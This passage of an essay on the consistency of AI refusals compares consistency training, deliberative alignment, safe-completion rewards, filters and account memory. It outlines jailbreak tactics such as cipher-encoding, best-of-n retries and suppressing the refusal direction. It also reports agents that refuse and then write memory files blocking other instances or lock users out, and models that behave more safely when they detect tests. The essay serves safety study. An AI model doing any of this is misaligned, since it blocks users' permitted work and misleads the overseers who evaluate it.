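Whether the gain outweighed the drawbacks depends on the test. If we count every unanswered request as a refusal and compare ClearHarm with the last row, J rises from 0.30 to 0.70 with training on replies and to 0.43 with training on activations. With WildguardTest in place of ClearHarm, training on activations scores higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.65 for training on replies. This reversal could be due to chance, since there were only about 105 harmless prompts.

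Both variants also helped models hold to correct answers. Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion 68% of the time before training and about 80% after training with either variant, with no loss of accuracy on questions asked without a suggestion. But the suggestions in the training pairs were always wrong, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much. A model that disregarded users' opinions altogether would miss the information that an objection sometimes carries.

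Some of the evidence on whether this training strengthens a value or only hides a gap in it comes from Gemma 3 4B in the experiments on users' opinions. Training on replies made the model's output after the two prompts more alike, but its internal activity on them moved further apart. The model had learned to give matching answers without processing the prompts as the same question. Training on activations kept the internal activity close, so it looks more like a change in how the model understands the request, but it protected Gemini much less from jailbreaks.

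Neither variant can teach the model a consideration it lacks. If a model refuses the plain question about the cabinet because of the word "locked", consistency training will teach it to refuse for the same bad reason however the question is worded or framed. The training could also make a model consistently unsafe, so the researchers kept only pairs where the plain reply was a refusal.

### Reasoning from written rules

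Another approach is to teach the model the text of its safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers, as OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes. Under older methods, developers used written rules to label examples of good and bad replies, and the model had to infer the rules from the examples.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It puts the relevant rules in the standing instructions, sends a request and records the model's reasoning and reply. Another model, given the rules, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the instructions and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that the model has to recall the rules. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards replies that follow the rules.

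Comparing a request with the rules before answering could reduce the effect of wording. In one published example, a user asked in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police couldn't trace. A model that reacted to alarming words would have found none in the encoded message. OpenAI's o1 decoded it, noted that the user seemed to be trying to get around its policy, compared the request with the rules and refused.

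OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks and at answering harmless ones that sounded dangerous. A model that refused everything could not improve at both. The method also worked in kinds of situations that the training had not covered. It takes more time and computation because the model has to write out its reasoning before it can refuse.

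Refusals can remain partly random after training on safety reasoning, at least in small models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained open models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones, then sampled eight replies to each harmful request at a temperature of 0.7. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single reply had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The unsafe replies still tended to contain reasoning, so writing out reasoning did not guarantee that the model would act on it.

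The internal activity behind the unsafe replies was also closer to that of the original model, before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe behaviour to remnants of the original model. That may be right, but the activity behind a compliant reply would probably resemble the original model's anyway, because the original model complied more often.

They turned the similarity into a defence by drawing eight replies and sending the user the one least like the original model. This reverses a best-of-n attack, since the service makes the repeated attempts instead of the attacker. Averaged over 42 combinations of models, the defence cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests. It also lowered scores by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, and a service would have to pay for eight replies to deliver one.

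A service could also sample several responses to a request and go with the majority. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, the majority of nine responses will be refusals 98% of the time. The same increase would occur for a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses 80% of the time, because voting makes the model's usual decision more consistent without improving its judgement.

Reasoning from rules more plausibly strengthens a value, because it can make the decision depend on the considerations the rules name. This holds only to the extent that the reasoning determines the reply. It seemed to do so in the few cases where Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS 20B the start of an analysis and the model's verdict followed it.

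### Judging the answer

OpenAI trained o3 in this way too, and whether it refused could still depend on phrasing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the slightly more direct one outright. Neither request states an intention to hurt anyone. OpenAI attributes the inconsistency to training the model to judge the intent behind a request and then either comply or refuse.

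Safe completion instead scores the reply. One score, *s*, runs from 0 for a serious violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance with it. The other, *h*, measures how much the reply helps the user, either by doing the task or by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer. The reward in reinforcement learning is

r = h × s

Suppose a full set of dangerous instructions has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare apology has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview with safe alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. When OpenAI sent the engineering version of the request to GPT-5, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to fire regulations and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

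Judging replies by what they enable should make decisions about refusing more consistent, because a recipe enables the same things however the user asks for it. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour accordingly, and the main criterion is now whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Intent still counts when the user states it, as in OpenAI's example of the spherical bomb.

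Multiplying h by s gives the model some incentive to commit minor violations. A fuller reply with h = 1 and a minor violation that lowers s to 0.7 earns a reward of 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 for the safe overview. OpenAI intends the intermediate scores for low-severity cases, so the harm should be limited.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained one when the user's intent was unclear. When the intent was plainly malicious, the two were about equally safe, except that the safe-completion model did slightly worse on requests about illicit behaviour. OpenAI thinks the model's additional failures there were probably less severe. People who compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts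 found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained one 30% of the time, and rated the two about equally safe.

GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by wider margins, 9 percentage points in safety on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts about dangerous biology, 15% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

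There is less evidence that safe completion reduces flips. OpenAI sampled four replies to each prompt but reported averages, which don't show how often the four disagreed. The two pyrotechnic requests illustrate the problem in o3, but the main experiments did not compare different wordings of one request.

When the information itself is dangerous, the method seems to strengthen a value, because it trains the model to respond to what its reply would make possible. It is less suited to a request about opening a locked filing cabinet, because the steps are the same for an owner and a burglar, and a model that considered only the steps would treat both alike. The method also makes things harder for some honest users. A licensed pyrotechnician, for example, gets the checklist but has to find the figures elsewhere.

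*Safe completion* can also mean changing only how a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives, and leaves the boundary between refusing and helping unchanged. Users may find these refusals easier to accept, but there is no reason to expect the method to make them more consistent.

### Filters and account memory

A company can also leave the model unchanged and make the service around it consistent. Filters may check the request, the reply or the model's internal activity. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, summarises an October 2026 article by the journalist Arthur Holland Michel in *MIT Technology Review*, which likens these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a request succeeds only if it passes through a hole in every slice.

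How much a filter adds to a model's own refusals depends on whether the two miss the same requests. Suppose the model answers 10% of a set of harmful requests and the filter misses 10% of the same set. If the failures are unrelated, 1% of the requests get through, but if the same disguise defeats both, 10% still do.

Extra layers also cost more and use more electricity. Companies have therefore turned to probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity and that developers can correct within weeks, according to Guillaud. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that filters can have a large effect. Filters can also greatly hinder researchers, as Fable 5's classifier did when it blocked their biology questions.

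Account memory, a record of what a user has asked across conversations, gives the service information that is unavailable to the model or to a filter on a single message. With this record, starting a new conversation no longer hides the plan to read a colleague's papers or the forty failed attempts. The company can also use it to limit attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1.4% chance of success, suspending the account after five attempts instead of a hundred cuts the chance of any success from 76% to 7%. An attacker would then need twenty accounts to make the same hundred attempts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

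More troublingly, agents can create a similar memory for themselves. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) objects to agents that refuse a task and then write memory files to prevent other instances from completing it, or lock users out of their own systems. Such memory files make a refusal more consistent, but they also turn one mistaken judgement into a policy that every later instance receives without the user's agreement. hadad thinks the AI should stop and say that it can't continue, leaving decisions such as banning an account to the provider.

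Filters and account memory don't change the model itself, so someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave both out.

### When one compliant copy is enough

For some dangers, refusing in most conversations is not enough. Once someone has obtained dangerous instructions, as GAO's investigators did, they can copy them, however many times the model refused in other conversations.

Anthropic also wants refusals to restrain people who seek power illegitimately. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic observes that such people have traditionally needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and employees. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help them, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

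The need for human cooperation is a useful check on a plot partly because people differ. If a plot needs 100 officials and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.6%. A hundred copies of one model share their weights, so their decisions are far from independent. If they refuse because they recognise what the plot is for, all 100 may refuse, which would be a stronger check than the officials. But if their refusals depend on wording, a wording that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest.

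Refusals that depend on chance are little better. If each copy refuses 99% of the time, the plotter can discard the refusals and keep asking, completing 100 tasks after about 10,000 requests. An official who refuses remembers the order and may warn somebody, but a model instance that loses its context after refusing does neither, unless the service keeps a record that someone else can read.

Such records help against customers, but much less against the people who run the service, who could delete the records and switch off the filters. That leaves the model's own disposition, so a stable value would matter most here. But whoever controls the weights can retrain the model, or suppress its refusal direction as Arditi and colleagues did with open models. They might need engineers to do this, and the engineers could refuse. A consistent model therefore makes some abuses harder and perhaps more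 visible, but it can't replace the human checks around it.

### The case against firmer refusals

Holland Michel argues in his article that we are putting too much faith in AI to say no. He writes that refusals will never be completely reliable because they rest on probabilities. In one of his examples, the health-policy researcher Ryan McBain repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide, and it generally refused but occasionally did not. Holland Michel also compares developers' limited understanding of refusals to a mechanic admitting that nobody knows exactly what happens when a driver presses the brake.

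The main concerns are how often a refusal fails and whether someone can make it fail on purpose. The mere possibility of failure is a weak objection, since brakes also fail occasionally. A person in crisis who asks the same question several times may get past a refusal by chance, while an attacker can do so deliberately by searching for a wording that works.

The article also raises the opposite worry, that as AI gets better at refusing to cause harm, it could also get better at suppressing ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules. The training methods have no built-in protection against this. Consistency training would work on pairs in which the model declined to criticise a government just as it works on pairs about weapons. Guillaud also raises the prospect of restrictions tailored to each user's presumed intentions, which account memory would make easier.

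Training models to refuse more consistently could also make their mistakes harder to get around. If a model wrongly refuses a virologist's request 60% of the time, two more attempts will usually get an answer, but if training raises that rate to 100%, retrying will never work. Inconsistency gives wrongly refused users a crude way to appeal, though it favours the most persistent users, including attackers.

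On the other hand, a consistent mistake is easier to find and correct than an occasional one, because a developer can reproduce it. Irpan and colleagues also argue that their method keeps up with policy changes because it draws its examples from the current model, whereas a fixed collection of old replies would keep training the model on rules the company has dropped. Using the current model helps only if its reply to the plain prompt has already improved. Someone must also notice the mistake, which is less likely when the people refused have nowhere to report it. Firm refusals seem easiest to defend for severe and widely condemned harms, and hardest for contested speech.

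### Models that recognise tests

Developers test whether these methods have worked, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If a model refuses more firmly when a request looks like a test, its refusals depend on a surface cue. For example, if it complied with 0.1% of harmful requests that look like tests and 2% of those that look like ordinary use, the published results would understate its failure rate in ordinary use by a factor of 20.

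Rewording the requests might not reveal this, because every version could still look like a test. Drawing more samples would only measure the 0.1% more precisely. The prompts OpenAI took from real ChatGPT use are a better guide in this respect than standard collections of harmful requests, whose blunt wording few real users would choose. Tests of agents are harder to disguise because they may need an invented company with files and colleagues.

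A more direct check would use pairs of requests that differ only in signs of a test, such as an implausible file name or an obviously fictional company. An experimenter could compare refusal rates within each pair, and a developer could use the pairs for consistency training. But in Gemma 3 4B, training on replies made the outputs match while the internal processing moved apart. If the same happened here, the model might still distinguish tests from real requests, and it could respond to them differently when the signs of a test were ones the developer hadn't thought to vary.
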